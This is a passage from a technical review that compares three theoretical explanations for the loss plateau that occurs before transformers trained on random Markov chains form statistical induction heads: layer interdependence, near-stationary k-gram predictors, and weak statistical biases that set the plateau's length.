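In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti and colleagues had already trained a two-layer network on their task with trigger tokens, and it also seemed to learn its second layer first. They showed how a few gradient steps, taken from the top layer downwards, can build an induction head. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) points out that this argument is heuristic and uses a modified transformer. The argument also assumes an alphabet much larger than the context, whereas estimating transition probabilities requires a context much longer than the alphabet.

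Nichani and colleagues prove the second half of the account, that layer one finds the right token once layer two matches weakly. Their result covers any number of states, keeps the softmax in both layers, and applies to more than Markov chains. In their task, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position that is the same in every sequence. If a position has a parent, its token is drawn from the row of P for the parent's token. In a Markov chain, the parent is always the previous position. The network has to discover each position's parent separately, because layer one has its own score for every pair of positions.

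Layer two starts as a small number β_0 times the identity matrix and stays fixed while layer one trains. Apart from a factor that comes from the softmax and a small error, the gradient then raises the score of position i for an earlier position j in proportion to β_0 g_ij, where

g_ij = E[ Σ_{s,s′} (P_ss′ / π_s′) · Pr(x_j = s, x_i = s′) ] − 1

and E is the average over transition matrices. The factor β_0 is this model's form of the dependence between layers: without any matching in layer two, layer one has no gradient.

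If j is the parent of i, the joint probability is π_s P_ss′, and g_ij becomes the average of Σ π_s P_ss′² / π_s′ − 1. This is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, which is zero if they are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other.

The rest of the proof uses the data processing inequality, which states that information cannot increase along a chain of dependence. If token j affects token i only through the parent, j cannot be more informative about i than the parent is. For any j other than the parent, Nichani and colleagues show that g_ij is at most the average of the information that the parent carries about i and the information that j carries about i. Under their assumptions, j carries strictly less information about i than the parent does, so the parent always has the largest g_ij.

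For a two-state Markov chain, these quantities reduce to powers of λ. The information between tokens n steps apart is λ²ⁿ, and the signal for looking n steps back is the average of λⁿ⁺¹. The inequality becomes λⁿ⁺¹ ≤ (λ² + λ²ⁿ)/2. With a and b drawn uniformly, the signal is 1/6 for one step back, zero for two, 1/15 for three and zero for four. So the alternation between odd and even distances also appears in a model with a softmax in both layers. The signal for the current token is also zero here, unlike in the minimal model, partly because the task draws the last token uniformly instead of from the chain.

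The parent's score grows fastest from the first step, so its lead keeps growing until layer one puts nearly all its attention on the parent. Nichani and colleagues then freeze layer one and train layer two, whose matching strength rises to the order of log T for a Markov chain. The resulting loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sequence gets longer. The trained network also predicts well on chains unlike those in training, as long as no transition probability is too close to zero.

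The proof assumes that layer two already matches slightly, but the first half of Edelman and colleagues' account has to explain how that matching arises. With a small β_0, both layers start with nearly even attention, so the network starts close to the unigram predictor. The proof therefore describes how a network can leave the unigram stage, given slight matching. Nichani and colleagues also trained two-layer attention-only transformers without fixing either layer in advance and found the same final weights, with layer one encoding the parents and layer two close to a multiple of the identity. This confirms what the layers learn, but not the order in which they learn it.

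### From two steps to a whole training run

The analogy between the minimal model and a transformer is weakest at the first step. In the minimal model, the diagonal of W grows because it rescales all the token counts together by an amount that depends on the current state. The softmax in a transformer's second layer cancels any amount that all positions share, so the layer cannot learn matching this way. It would have to learn from the slight differences between the averages that layer one has copied to different positions. These differences provide some signal, but the four-to-one ratio between diagonal and off-diagonal entries doesn't measure its size.

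The optimiser also differs. The argument that W moves faster than v compares the sizes of their gradients under plain gradient descent, which Edelman and colleagues also used to train the minimal model. They trained the transformers with AdamW, whose separate step sizes for each parameter remove much of that difference. The claim about direction, that a consistent push towards the previous token requires some matching in layer two, still holds under AdamW.

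An analysis of two steps also cannot predict the length of a plateau that lasts more than a thousand updates. The first version covers only two states and a margin loss that never saturates. The published version uses cross-entropy but approximates it near zero weights. Its error estimates also assume a positive lower bound on the transition probabilities, which the flat Dirichlet distribution doesn't provide.

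Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that whether transformers learn layer two first is still an open question. Their best evidence is the alternation in layer one, because their explanation predicts it and it serves no purpose in the finished circuit. The alternation fits a weak form of the explanation well, in which a little matching has to come before layer one can find the previous token. It doesn't establish the stronger form, in which layer two is largely finished before layer one starts.

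## Second explanation: simple predictors are places where the gradient almost vanishes

Varre and colleagues calculate the gradient of the expected loss for a transformer that already computes the unigram predictor, rather than following training from its first steps. The gradient is zero or close to zero, as it is for every k-gram predictor simpler than the one the task requires. Gradient descent moves in proportion to the gradient, so training slows down near these parameter settings even though a much better predictor exists.

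### Prediction error times score function

Let q_j be the true probability that the next token is j, given the chain and the whole sequence so far, and p_j the probability that the network gives it. The expected loss is −E[Σ_j q_j ln p_j], where E averages over chains and sequences. Its derivative with respect to a parameter θ is −E[Σ_j q_j ∂ ln p_j/∂θ]. The network's probabilities always sum to one, so Σ_j p_j ∂ ln p_j/∂θ = Σ_j ∂p_j/∂θ = 0. Adding this zero gives

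∂L/∂θ = E[ Σ_j (p_j − q_j) · ∂ ln p_j/∂θ ].

The first factor is the prediction error. The second is the score function, which measures how strongly the parameter affects the log-probability of each token (unrelated to attention scores). Their product can average to zero even if the errors are large.

Suppose the score function depends only on the chain and the last few tokens. It then has the same value for all sequences from that chain with that ending, so only their average error affects the gradient. Averaging q over everything that could have come before the ending gives the true probability of the next token given the ending alone. If the network predicts exactly this probability, the average error is zero for every chain and every ending, and so is the gradient. Varre and colleagues prove this sufficient condition. It isn't specific to Markov chains, and the tokens the score function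 depends on need not be the most recent ones.

For the unigram predictor, the ending is empty. The network predicts π_j whatever the current state is, and after state i its error for state j is π_j − P_ij. The chain spends a share π_i of its time in state i, so the average error is

Σ_i π_i (π_j − P_ij) = π_j − π_j = 0,

because πP = π. In the chain with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the unigram predictor always gives state 1 a probability of 0.8. The true value is 0.9 after state 1 and 0.4 after state 2, so the errors are −0.1 and +0.4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they cancel exactly. The network is wrong at every position, but a parameter that has the same effect after both states can't exploit this, since whatever it gains after one state it loses after the other. Only a parameter whose effect depends on the current state could help.

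This explanation applies even when token frequencies don't help prediction. In a doubly stochastic chain, the unigram and uniform predictors coincide, and the errors cancel in the same way. This is consistent with the eight-state networks, which plateaued even when counting tokens had barely improved their predictions.

The same reasoning applies to a bigram predictor in a task where the next token depends on the last two. Suppose the current token is C, and the token before it is equally likely to be A or B. If the next token is A with probability 0.9 after AC and 0.3 after BC, the bigram predictor gives A a probability of 0.6 in both cases. Its errors of −0.3 and +0.3 cancel in the gradient for any parameter that can't respond to the token before C. In general, a k-gram predictor is correct on average given the last k − 1 tokens, and its remaining errors depend on tokens further back.

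### Settings for each k-gram predictor

To apply the condition, Varre and colleagues need a network whose score function ignores the earlier tokens. They use a simplified two-layer transformer in which the outputs of different heads occupy separate blocks of a vector instead of being added together. Each head in layer one has its own table of attention scores for every pair of positions, and a value matrix that is applied to its output. Layer two has a single head, with a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, which determine its attention scores. This head averages the original tokens, so its output is already a list of probabilities and needs no final softmax.

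When the next token depends on the last n − 1 tokens, layer one needs n − 1 heads. For a k-gram estimator with k < n, the first k − 1 heads each copy one of the last k − 1 tokens, and the remaining heads have zero value matrices. For n = 3, the settings are as follows.

| Predictor | First head | Second head | Attention in layer two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Off | Off | Even |
| Bigram | Copies the token one step back | Off | Matches one token |
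| Trigram | Copies the token one step back | Copies the token two steps back | Matches two tokens |

A constant c sets the sharpness of the attention in both layers. An active head gives the position it copies from an attention score of c and every other position zero. In layer two, position i gets the attention score

c × (number of l from 1 to k − 1 with x_{i−l} = x_{T+1−l}),

which counts how many of the tokens before position i agree with the tokens before the one to be predicted. As c grows, only the positions where all k − 1 agree keep any weight, and the output approaches the k-gram estimator.

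The softmax restricts the score function at these settings. When an attention weight is close to zero, its derivative is too, so only the matching positions contribute. These positions all follow the same k − 1 tokens, and the inactive heads supply no information that could tell them apart. In a long sequence, how often each token occurs at these positions depends only on the chain and those k − 1 tokens, so the condition holds.

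Much of the gradient vanishes without any cancellation of errors. An inactive head gets no gradient because the parts of Q and K that would read its output are also zero. An active head attends so sharply that a small change in its attention scores hardly affects its output. When k is two or more, only the gradient of K needs the errors to cancel in order to vanish. Infinite weights would also make the gradient vanish at many settings that predict badly, so the argument for the k-gram predictors depends on the gradient of K.

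### How close to zero the gradient is

At finite sequence length and finite c, Varre and colleagues bound the size of the gradient by two terms, up to constant factors:

√c · E‖p̂_k − p_k‖² + T √c e^(−c).

Here p̂_k is the k-gram estimate from the sequence, and p_k is the true distribution of the next token given the last k − 1 tokens. The first term comes from estimating probabilities from a limited number of tokens, and the second from attention that isn't perfectly sharp. The paper gives the first term as falling exponentially with T, but the expected squared error of a frequency estimate falls only as 1/T. The conclusion still holds after this correction, since both terms go to zero if, for example, c grows as 2 ln T.

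The bound holds for any sequence length, so it also covers a loss averaged over all positions. In that case, it guarantees only that long contexts contribute little to the gradient. Predictions early in the sequence, based on a few tokens, can still supply a gradient.

The unigram setting is a special case in which the gradient is exactly zero at every sequence length. Q, K and the value matrices in layer one are all zero, and each affects the output only when multiplied by another of them, so changing any one alone has no effect. The zero gradient depends on how the attention scores are parameterized, not on the averaging argument. If a single matrix replaced the product of Q and K, as W does in the minimal model of Edelman and colleagues, layer two could immediately adjust its attention according to the current token.

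In two-state chains drawn from the flat Dirichlet distribution, neighbouring tokens match with an average probability of 0.591, and distant tokens with 0.614. A state is therefore slightly less likely to repeat than its frequency suggests, and a network can lower its loss by giving slightly less weight to earlier occurrences of the current state. The best such adjustment lowers the loss by only about 0.001 nats. With a single matrix, the gradient at the unigram setting would therefore be small but not zero. With separate Q and K, the gradient is zero, but the loss falls if both matrices change together in the right direction. The unigram setting is therefore not even a local minimum, although changing the matrices in this direction does not bring the network close to an induction head.

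Varre and colleagues also outline an extension to ordinary transformers, in which layers add their outputs together and layer two has a trainable value matrix. The final softmax then needs logarithms of probabilities as input, but attention produces the probabilities themselves, so the extension adds a perceptron to compute the logarithms. They derive the gradient for the new value matrix and only sketch the rest.

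### What the heads do at each transition

In the experiment where the simplified transformer with two first-layer heads passed through all three predictors, Varre and colleagues used Adam, a close relative of AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. They trained for 16,384 updates of 128 sequences each, or about two million sequences in total. They drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, which produces more uneven rows than the flat distribution, and measured the test loss on 65,536 further sequences.

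This model can only output a weighted average of the tokens in its context. Its attention scores are small at initialization, so it weights those tokens almost evenly and starts close to the unigram predictor. It therefore skips the uniform stage and doesn't have to learn the unigram stage.

The second plateau differs from the bigram setting in the table, where the second head is off. Here the second head also copied the previous token, until it moved one step further back at the next transition. Varre and colleagues cover this case separately and argue from symmetry that the gradient also vanishes if several heads copy the same token.

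The theorem is about infinite sequences. The plateaus still appear in sequences of 32 tokens from an alphabet of five, where each symbol occurs only about six times. The plateau levels and the attention maps are good evidence that training pauses near the predicted settings, but weaker evidence about why it pauses there, because neither measures the expected gradient.

Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so a small but steady gradient would not slow it down much. At a stationary point, however, the gradients from individual batches point in varying directions and average to zero, so Adam takes sizeable steps that largely cancel. The length of a plateau under Adam therefore depends on how large the average gradient is compared with the noise, and the theorem covers only the average.

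### From one saddle to the next

A saddle is a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Networks that start with small weights often pass close to a series of saddles, pausing near each one and then improving quickly. Saxe and colleagues (2014) described these stages in linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2023) studied them in transformers with diagonal weight matrices.

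*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general account. It measures the simplicity of a solution by the number of units it needs, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. Suppose a network with one head has reached the best solution it can represent. If we add a second head with identical attention and divide the output weights between the two, the predictions stay the same and all gradients remain zero. The small network's solution is therefore a stationary point of the larger network, usually a saddle.

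Zhang and colleagues also show that two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal as long as the steps are very small. The larger network then behaves like the smaller one until something separates the two units. The bigram plateau above is consistent with this, since two heads that both copy the previous token act as one head, and the next stage begins when they diverge.

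Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why training adds one unit at a time, which apply to different architectures. In linear networks, the cause is in the data. Near zero, the weights grow as e^(st) along each direction in the data, where s is the strength of the correlation between input and output along that direction. The weights along the strongest direction grow much larger than the others, so the network learns that direction first.

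In linear attention, which omits the softmax, the initial weights decide. Each head grows roughly according to dv/dt = v², so that

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t).

If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still below 0.04. This small initial difference is enough to make them learn in distinct stages.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that these mechanisms have different consequences. When all correlations in the data are equally strong, the intermediate plateaus disappear in linear networks but only shorten in linear attention. Adding heads shortens the plateaus in linear attention because it brings the largest initial values closer together, while adding neurons to a linear network makes little difference. Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus in both, and if the random initial weights are large enough, the stages generally disappear.

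The theory does not yet cover the step from unigram to bigram prediction. Zhang and colleagues analyze the dynamics only for networks with a single attention layer, but the statistical induction head needs two. For deeper networks, they offer a conjecture and leave open which layers add units at each stage. The softmax is another obstacle. In linear attention, a head with zero query and key weights outputs nothing, but a softmax head with the same weights still averages the tokens, which is all the unigram predictor needs. The unigram stage therefore uses a unit that would count as not yet learned under the theory.

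In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero weights in deep networks without attention. Along this direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so at least twice as large in the sixteenth layer. The deeper layers are therefore biased from the start towards solutions that are simple in the sense of being low-rank.

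### Arriving, staying and leaving

A vanishing gradient explains why training lingers near the unigram predictor, but not why it gets there first, since the k-gram settings for larger k are nearly stationary too. The simplified transformer gets there first because its architecture places the untrained network close to the unigram setting. An ordinary transformer also begins with nearly even attention, but it must still learn to turn the resulting average into a prediction.

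*Focus and Dilution* (2026) gives a reason that part comes first in an attention model with small initial weights. Near zero, the weights outside the attention scores have a gradient proportional to their own size, so they grow exponentially and soon settle into a rank-one structure. The corresponding term in the gradient of the query and key weights vanishes, so those weights stay near their initial size throughout this stage. This supplies the missing explanation for the order, but it relies on how training behaves near zero, not on the stationarity of the unigram predictor.

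How long training stays near the stationary point depends on how close it comes and how quickly the loss falls around that point. If a small deviation from the point, of size ε, grows at a rate proportional to its size, the escape time is proportional to ln(1/ε). *Focus and Dilution* describes a stage of this kind. The loss is flatter in the direction of the induction head. In the simplified transformer, Q, K and a value matrix in layer one must all move away from zero before copying and matching affect the output, so the loss first changes with the product of three small numbers. Growth then follows dv/dt = v², and the escape time is proportional to 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is about 5 and 1/ε is 100. Layer one must also attend unevenly before the copied tokens carry useful information, which delays the escape further.

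These estimates assume plain gradient descent with tiny steps, so they indicate the rough size of the difference, not the number of updates. Varre and colleagues prove only that the gradient nearly vanishes. They attribute the eventual escape to curvature or noise but do not derive when it happens. Finite sequence length also introduces small biases into the gradient, and Gibson and colleagues use these to derive how the time to the bigram stage depends on sequence length.

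The location of the stationary points also does not determine which direction training takes when it leaves one. In a task that depends on the last two tokens, a predictor that uses only the token two steps back is as accurate on average as the bigram predictor. Varre and colleagues show how to make this predictor nearly stationary too, at least for sequences of fixed length, yet the first token that either head singled out in their experiment was the previous one. Building the two-steps-back predictor requires additional heads or a first layer that treats the last position differently. This requirement may make it harder for training to find, but it is a property of the circuit, not of the gradient at the unigram setting.

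Other models give similar results. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses a phase of training in which several attention patterns compete. If both the value weights and the attention start out at least as close to one pattern as to every other, training converges to that pattern. The path training takes between stationary points also depends on the optimiser. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant that favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Under a mild condition, both have the same stationary points in a multi-head attention model, but they divide their early learning differently among the features of the data.

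## Third explanation: weak statistical biases set how long the plateau lasts

Near the unigram predictor, the gradient is small, but usually not zero for sequences of a few hundred tokens. Gibson and colleagues calculate this small gradient. In their account, two weak regularities of random Markov chains push both attention layers towards the induction head from the start of training, and the plateau lasts until these pushes have built the circuit. The calculation assumes a new chain for every sequence, so no memorising circuit competes with the induction head.

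### A transformer reduced by symmetry

A full transformer has too many parameters for such a calculation, so Gibson and colleagues first simplify the architecture. Each state enters as a one-hot vector, with a one for that state and zeros elsewhere. The two attention layers write to separate blocks of a longer vector, which makes the value matrices and the first perceptron unnecessary. Their full transformer uses rotary encoding, which encodes distance by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The simplified model instead learns a score for each distance. A weighted average replaces the final perceptron.

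The task is symmetric because the Dirichlet distribution treats all states alike. The diagonal entries of each S × S matrix therefore have the same average gradient, and so do the off-diagonal entries. A constant added to all the entries of an attention matrix cancels in the softmax, so only the difference between diagonal and off-diagonal entries matters, and a single number can describe each matrix.

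Apart from the scores for distance, eight free parameters remain: one for matching by content in layer one, four for matching by content in layer two, and three for the readout. Gibson and colleagues call this network the symmetry-constrained, attention-only transformer, or SA-transformer. Its prediction is a weighted average of four distributions, one for each path from input to output. The readout weights w_A to w_D are non-negative and sum to one, so only three are free.

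| Path | Weight | Prediction under even attention | Role in the finished circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token directly | w_A | Repeat the current token | None |
| Layer one only | w_B | Token frequencies | None |
| Layer two only | w_C | Token frequencies | Bigram predictor |
| Both layers | w_D | Token frequencies, tilted towards early tokens | None |

The experiments used sequences of a fixed length and scored only the prediction after the last token. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 and batches of 256 sequences. All attention parameters started at zero and each readout weight at one quarter. When the full matrices trained freely, as a test of the symmetry argument, the diagonal entries did grow equally. Attention changed mainly through two strengths, the previous-token attention δ and the matching attention β. Layer one's content matching,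 layer two's distance scores and the other three parts of layer two's matching stayed at zero. The loss still plateaued and then dropped sharply.

### Why token frequencies come first

Three of the four paths already estimate the token frequencies at the start, so the only error left to correct is the excess weight on repeating the current token. With ten equally frequent states, the untrained network gives the current state a probability of 0.325 and every other state 0.075. Averaged over chains, each state comes next with probability 0.1. This error raises the loss by about 0.14 nats.

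Gradient descent corrects it by lowering w_A. Near zero, the gradient pulls w_A down with a force of roughly S times w_A. Longer sequences weaken the forces that build the induction head, but not this one. The network therefore settles first at the unigram predictor, where w_A = 0 and w_B = w_C = w_D = 1/3. It gets there by changing only the readout, while β and δ stay close to zero.

The first drop in this model differs slightly from the one Edelman and colleagues observed. The SA-transformer cannot produce the uniform predictor when token frequencies are uneven, because its output is always an average of tokens from the sequence. An ordinary transformer starts near the uniform predictor and must still learn the final map from that average to a prediction. The explanation applies there to the extent that this step also needs no change in the attention patterns.

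### A saddle with a slight tilt

Gibson and colleagues expand the loss in powers of β and δ around the plateau. A simplified version of the calculation treats every long average as equal to its expected value. If δ is zero, layer one copies the same mixture π to every position, so layer two has no differences to match on and β has no effect. If β is zero, layer two attends evenly. Raising δ then changes which tokens layer one copies, but each of these tokens also has the distribution π, so the prediction stays the same on average. The loss therefore changes only when both β and δ are nonzero, and the leading change is proportional to βδ.

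The plateau would then be a saddle. The loss falls equally whether β and δ are both positive or both negative. In the negative direction, layer one puts less attention on the previous token, and layer two puts less attention on positions whose copied content matches the current token. This cannot lead to an induction head, because layer one can at most reduce the previous token's weight from 1/T to zero. The quick calculation doesn't explain why training always takes the positive direction.

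A more careful calculation keeps the correlations between neighbouring tokens. To leading order, the loss is

L ≈ L_unigram − (1/T) · [w_B F_1 δ + w_C I H_T β(1 + δ)],

where H_T = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is close to ln T + 0.577. The numbers F_1 and I depend only on the distribution of the chains, and both are positive for the Dirichlet distribution. The two new linear terms tilt the saddle towards positive β and positive δ.

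### The push on layer one

The term in δ comes from the path through layer one alone. If layer one gives slightly more weight to the token just before the current one, this path raises the predicted probability that the same token will come next. This lowers the loss if the chain tends to return to the state it was in two steps earlier.

The size of the effect follows in three steps.

1. A small δ changes the predicted probability of state j by (w_B δ/T) · (1[x_{T−1} = j] − n_j/T).
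2. If the current state is m, the next state is j with probability P_mj. By Bayes' rule, the previous state was j with probability π_j P_jm / π_m.
3. Under the logarithmic loss, a small addition to the probability of the correct state j is worth 1/π_j per unit. Weighting by this value and by how often each m and j occur gives Σ_{m,j} P_mj P_jm − 1, times w_B/T.

The average of this sum over all chains is

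F_1 = (S − 1) / (S²α + S),

where α is the parameter of the Dirichlet distribution. For ten states and the flat distribution (α = 1), F_1 is 9/110, or about 0.08.

With ten states, the whole bias comes from states that repeat. For two different states, P_mj and P_jm belong to different rows, so they are independent and their product averages 1/100. The ninety such products add up to 0.9, which is what chance alone would give. The ten squares P_mm² add up to 0.18 instead of 0.1, because the average of a square is larger than the square of the average. A state that has just repeated probably has a high chance of staying, so it is more likely than usual to repeat again. The effect is larger when the rows of P are more uneven, and F_1 rises to 0.45 with α = 0.1.

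F_1 is an average, and it can be negative for some kinds of chain. A three-state chain that always runs from A to B to C and back to A is never in its starting state two steps later, and its sum is −1. Training only on such cycles would at first push layer one away from the previous token.

The same calculation works for a token d steps back. The coefficient becomes F_d, the average over chains of Σ_m (P^(d+1))_mm − 1. For ten states, F_d shrinks quickly as d grows. For two states, it is the average of λ^(d+1), the same signal as in the analysis by Nichani and colleagues, with the same preference for odd distances. In their analysis, layer one received this signal only if layer two already matched slightly, but here it receives the signal without any matching.

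This weakens one piece of evidence for the first explanation, the early alternation in layer one's attention. In Edelman and colleagues' minimal model, the alternation appears only after layer two has begun to match, but that model has no direct path from layer one to the output. In a transformer with such a path, the alternation can arise in layer one independently of layer two.

### The push on layer two

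The term in β comes mainly from the path through layer two alone. Suppose the current token is C and A usually follows C. While δ is zero, layer one copies to each position an even average of all tokens up to that point. At positions holding an A, this average contains slightly more Cs than at other positions, because the token just before an A is more often a C than tokens elsewhere are. A positive β shifts weight to positions with a high share of Cs, so layer two gives slightly more weight to As, and A is the right prediction.

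The excess is small because it comes from one neighbour in a long average. At position r, the neighbour makes up 1/r of what layer one has copied. If the current state is m and position r holds state j, the share of m in the copied average exceeds π_m by about

(π_m / r) · (P_mj / π_j − 1).

Summing this over all positions gives H_T, and layer two's averaging divides the result by T. The push on β is therefore proportional to H_T/T, or roughly (log T)/T. At T = 1,024, H_T is about 7.5. Early positions contribute far more than late ones because their averages contain fewer tokens, so each neighbour counts for more.

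Weighting the excess by its value under the logarithmic loss, as before, gives the coefficient

I = average over chains of Σ_m π_m² (Σ_j P_mj² / π_j − 1).

The inner bracket measures how much row m of P differs from π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is never negative and is zero only if the row equals π. Every chain with dependent tokens therefore contributes a positive amount to I, including the cyclic chain that gave layer one the wrong signal.

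Another, smaller term arises because the token at position r is part of its own average. Gibson and colleagues could not prove that this term is never negative, but they found it negligible next to I for the Dirichlet distribution with ten states. It matters more with two states, where a state is slightly less likely to repeat than its frequency suggests. The term is then −0.023, but I is 0.068, so the net push on β is still positive.

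The factor 1 + δ in the loss connects this push to the product βδ in the quick calculation. Evenly spread attention already gives the previous token a weight of 1/r, and a small δ raises this to about (1 + δ)/r. The linear and product terms measure the same excess of Cs before As, but the linear term uses the original weight of 1/r and the product term uses the added weight of about δ/r.

So neither layer has to wait for the other, although each learns faster once the other has begun to change. The token frequencies don't have to be informative either. In a two-state chain with a = b, which is doubly stochastic, the contributions to F_1 and I are λ² and λ²/2, respectively, and both are positive unless the tokens are independent.

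### From slow drift to sudden drop

With the readout weights at one third, the two strengths grow at the rates

dβ/dt ≈ I H_T / (3T) and dδ/dt ≈ (F_1 + β I H_T) / (3T),

where t is training time. A rough estimate puts I near 0.08 for ten states, about the same as F_1. With T = 1,024, the loss at β = 1 and δ = 0.5 is then only about 0.0003 nats below the unigram loss. The loss curve looks flat even though both strengths are growing steadily.

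Gibson and colleagues conclude that the network does not depend on a rare random fluctuation to leave the plateau. A rough calculation supports this, at least for the push on δ. The gradient varies between sequences by far more than its average size, but this variation largely cancels over many sequences. With batches of 256 and ten states, the calculation suggests that the steady push outweighs the accumulated noise after fewer than ten updates.

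The drop is sudden because the softmax turns a steady increase in the scores into an exponential increase in the weights. A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect is. Let k = I H_T/(3T), leave out the direct push on δ, and replace 1 + δ with e^δ, which is how the previous token's weight grows as long as it remains small. Then

dβ/dt = k e^δ and dδ/dt = k β e^δ.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives δ = β²/2, and both strengths become infinite after a finite time, although in reality growth slows once the circuit works. Almost all of the visible change comes in the last 5 per cent of that time. δ is only 0.5 when 68 per cent of the time has passed, and 2 when 95 per cent has passed. At position 100, layer one gives the previous token 1.6 per cent of its attention at the first of these points and 7 per cent at the second, compared with 1 per cent under even attention.

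Gibson and colleagues mapped the loss beyond the plateau by computing it for many combinations of β and δ, using the best readout weights for each. The map has a nearly flat region around the origin and a second flat region at the bigram loss, with a steep cliff between them. Training reaches the cliff when β and δ are of order one.

The readout also changes. As the attention sharpens, the path through both layers becomes a worse predictor than token frequencies, so w_D falls. The path through layer one still predicts about as well as token frequencies, and w_B does not fall much until layer two's path has become the bigram predictor. The finished circuit does not use the path through layer one, even though this path supplied the main direct push on δ.

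### Removing one bias

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory's prediction for what happens without the direct push on δ. They generated each sequence as usual, then resampled the second-to-last token. This breaks the link between that token and the one to be predicted, so F_1 no longer has an effect. The rest of the sequence keeps its statistics, and the push on β remains.

Without F_1, layer one can learn only through its coupling to layer two. If β grows in proportion to t, so does the growth rate of δ, and δ therefore grows as t². The simulations matched this prediction: β grew as t in both settings, while δ grew as t on the original data and as t² on the altered data. On the altered data, δ also fluctuated until β was large enough to affect it. The network still reached the bigram predictor, so F_1 speeds up the start of learning but is not essential.

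According to the equations, δ cannot grow linearly for long on the original data either, because it is coupled to β there too. Its growth is linear only early in the plateau, before the coupling contributes as much as the direct push.

### How the plateau grows with sequence length

The second prediction concerns timing. If β sets the pace and its push is proportional to (log T)/T, the time to the bigram predictor should grow as

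T / log T.

If the loss covers every position, the push is an average over contexts of all lengths. Short contexts supply a stronger push than long ones, and the time becomes approximately

2T / (log T)².

When T rises from 256 to 1,024, the first formula predicts a plateau 3.2 times as long, and the second predicts one 2.6 times as long. If the length were proportional to T, the plateau would be four times as long. The second formula is an approximation, and the exact sum gives a factor of 2.7.

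Longer sequences delay the bigram predictor because, until the network has the circuit, the signal for learning it comes from single neighbours inside long averages, and longer averages dilute that signal. Longer sequences also allow better estimates of the transition probabilities, but the network can benefit from these only once it has the circuit.

Gibson and colleagues measured the time to the sharp drop in the SA-transformer, both with and without the direct push on δ. They also measured it in a two-layer transformer without the first perceptron, using eight random seeds, learned distance scores and gradient descent with momentum. The results followed T/log T closely. In another experiment, they restored the learned state vectors, the query, key and value matrices, and an output perceptron. With plain gradient descent, the plateau lengths were again consistent with the two formulas,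 one for training on the last position and one for training on all positions. These fits used three seeds and left both the starting value and the slope free, so they test the law's precise form less strictly than its general direction.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that a longer context also slows the emergence of induction heads in a different minimal task. It suggests that burstiness, the tendency of related items to cluster as they do in natural language, might help because it puts items of the same class closer together and so shortens the effective context. It also hypothesises that some position encodings could have a similar effect.

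The explanation for the logarithm is less certain than the measurements. Gibson and colleagues argue that β sets the timescale because it grows faster than δ. In their equations, β grows about seven times as fast as the direct push alone would move δ at T = 1,024. But the equations treat β as one parameter shared by all states. In the network they trained, each of the ten states has its own diagonal entry, which receives a signal only when that state is the current one. Under plain gradient descent, this slows β by a factor of about ten, so β and δ should start out growing at similar rates. The T/log T law still fits the simulations, but the equations alone do not show that β grows faster than δ in the trained network.

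### Where the scaling law fails

The law depends on the optimiser. If the gradients for sequences of different lengths differ only by a common factor, AdamW removes that factor when it rescales each parameter's steps. Consistent with this, when Gibson and colleagues trained the less reduced network with AdamW on all positions, the plateau's length hardly changed with T. When they trained on the last position only, the length still depended on T, which they attribute to noise from the small batches of 64 sequences.

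The prediction also depends on how the network encodes position, and it failed with rotary encodings. If the network has a separate score for each distance, layer one can strengthen its attention to the previous token by changing a single number. With a rotary encoding, attention to distance depends on the same weights that compare the contents of the vectors, and the theory does not describe how these weights develop.

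Many ordinary training setups fall under these exceptions. The full transformer in which Gibson and colleagues traced the four phases uses both AdamW and rotary encodings, so the scaling law does not apply to it directly. Edelman and colleagues also used AdamW and trained on all positions, so the law gives no reason to expect their plateaus to grow with sequence length.

The size of the initial weights also matters. In a network with learned matrices, β is the product of the vectors for the states, layer one's value matrix, and layer two's query and key matrices. The larger these factors are, the more a given change in one of them changes the product. Gibson and colleagues compared two starting sizes at T = 1,024. With large initial weights, β grew much faster, still roughly in proportion to t. The coupling then dominated the growth of δ, which was quadratic both with and without the resampled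 token. With small initial weights, neither β nor δ followed the simple laws.

The behaviour at small weights also connects this account with the stationary points that Varre and colleagues found. At their unigram stationary point, the query, key and first-layer value matrices are exactly zero, and so is the gradient. Gibson and colleagues' SA-transformer replaces the product of these matrices with a single number, which the statistical bias can change immediately. A network with small but non-zero matrices lies between these cases, because the bias has an effect but must first enlarge the matrices through which it acts. This can lengthen the plateau well beyond the T/log T prediction.

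## What separates the three explanations

The three explanations mostly answer different questions. Edelman and colleagues explain why each layer needs the other, Varre and colleagues explain why training slows near the unigram predictor, and Gibson and colleagues explain how long it stays slow. The explanations differ on four points that experiments could settle: whether the plateau has any slope, which layer changes first, whether training has to pass through the unigram predictor, and which part of the circuit delays the rest.

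### Flat or tilted

The theorem of Varre and colleagues holds in the limit of infinite sequence length T. Gibson and colleagues calculate a slope proportional to (log T)/T for the matching strength β and to 1/T for the previous-token strength δ. Both slopes vanish in the same limit, so the two results don't contradict each other. Varre and colleagues call the infinite length a limitation and say it is unclear which estimator a transformer computes at finite length, even at the end of training.

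At finite length, the models differ because they build their attention scores differently. At the unigram setting of Varre and colleagues, the query, key and first-layer value matrices are all zero, and the gradient is zero for every sequence, not just on average. A network that starts exactly there therefore stays there, even with noise between batches.

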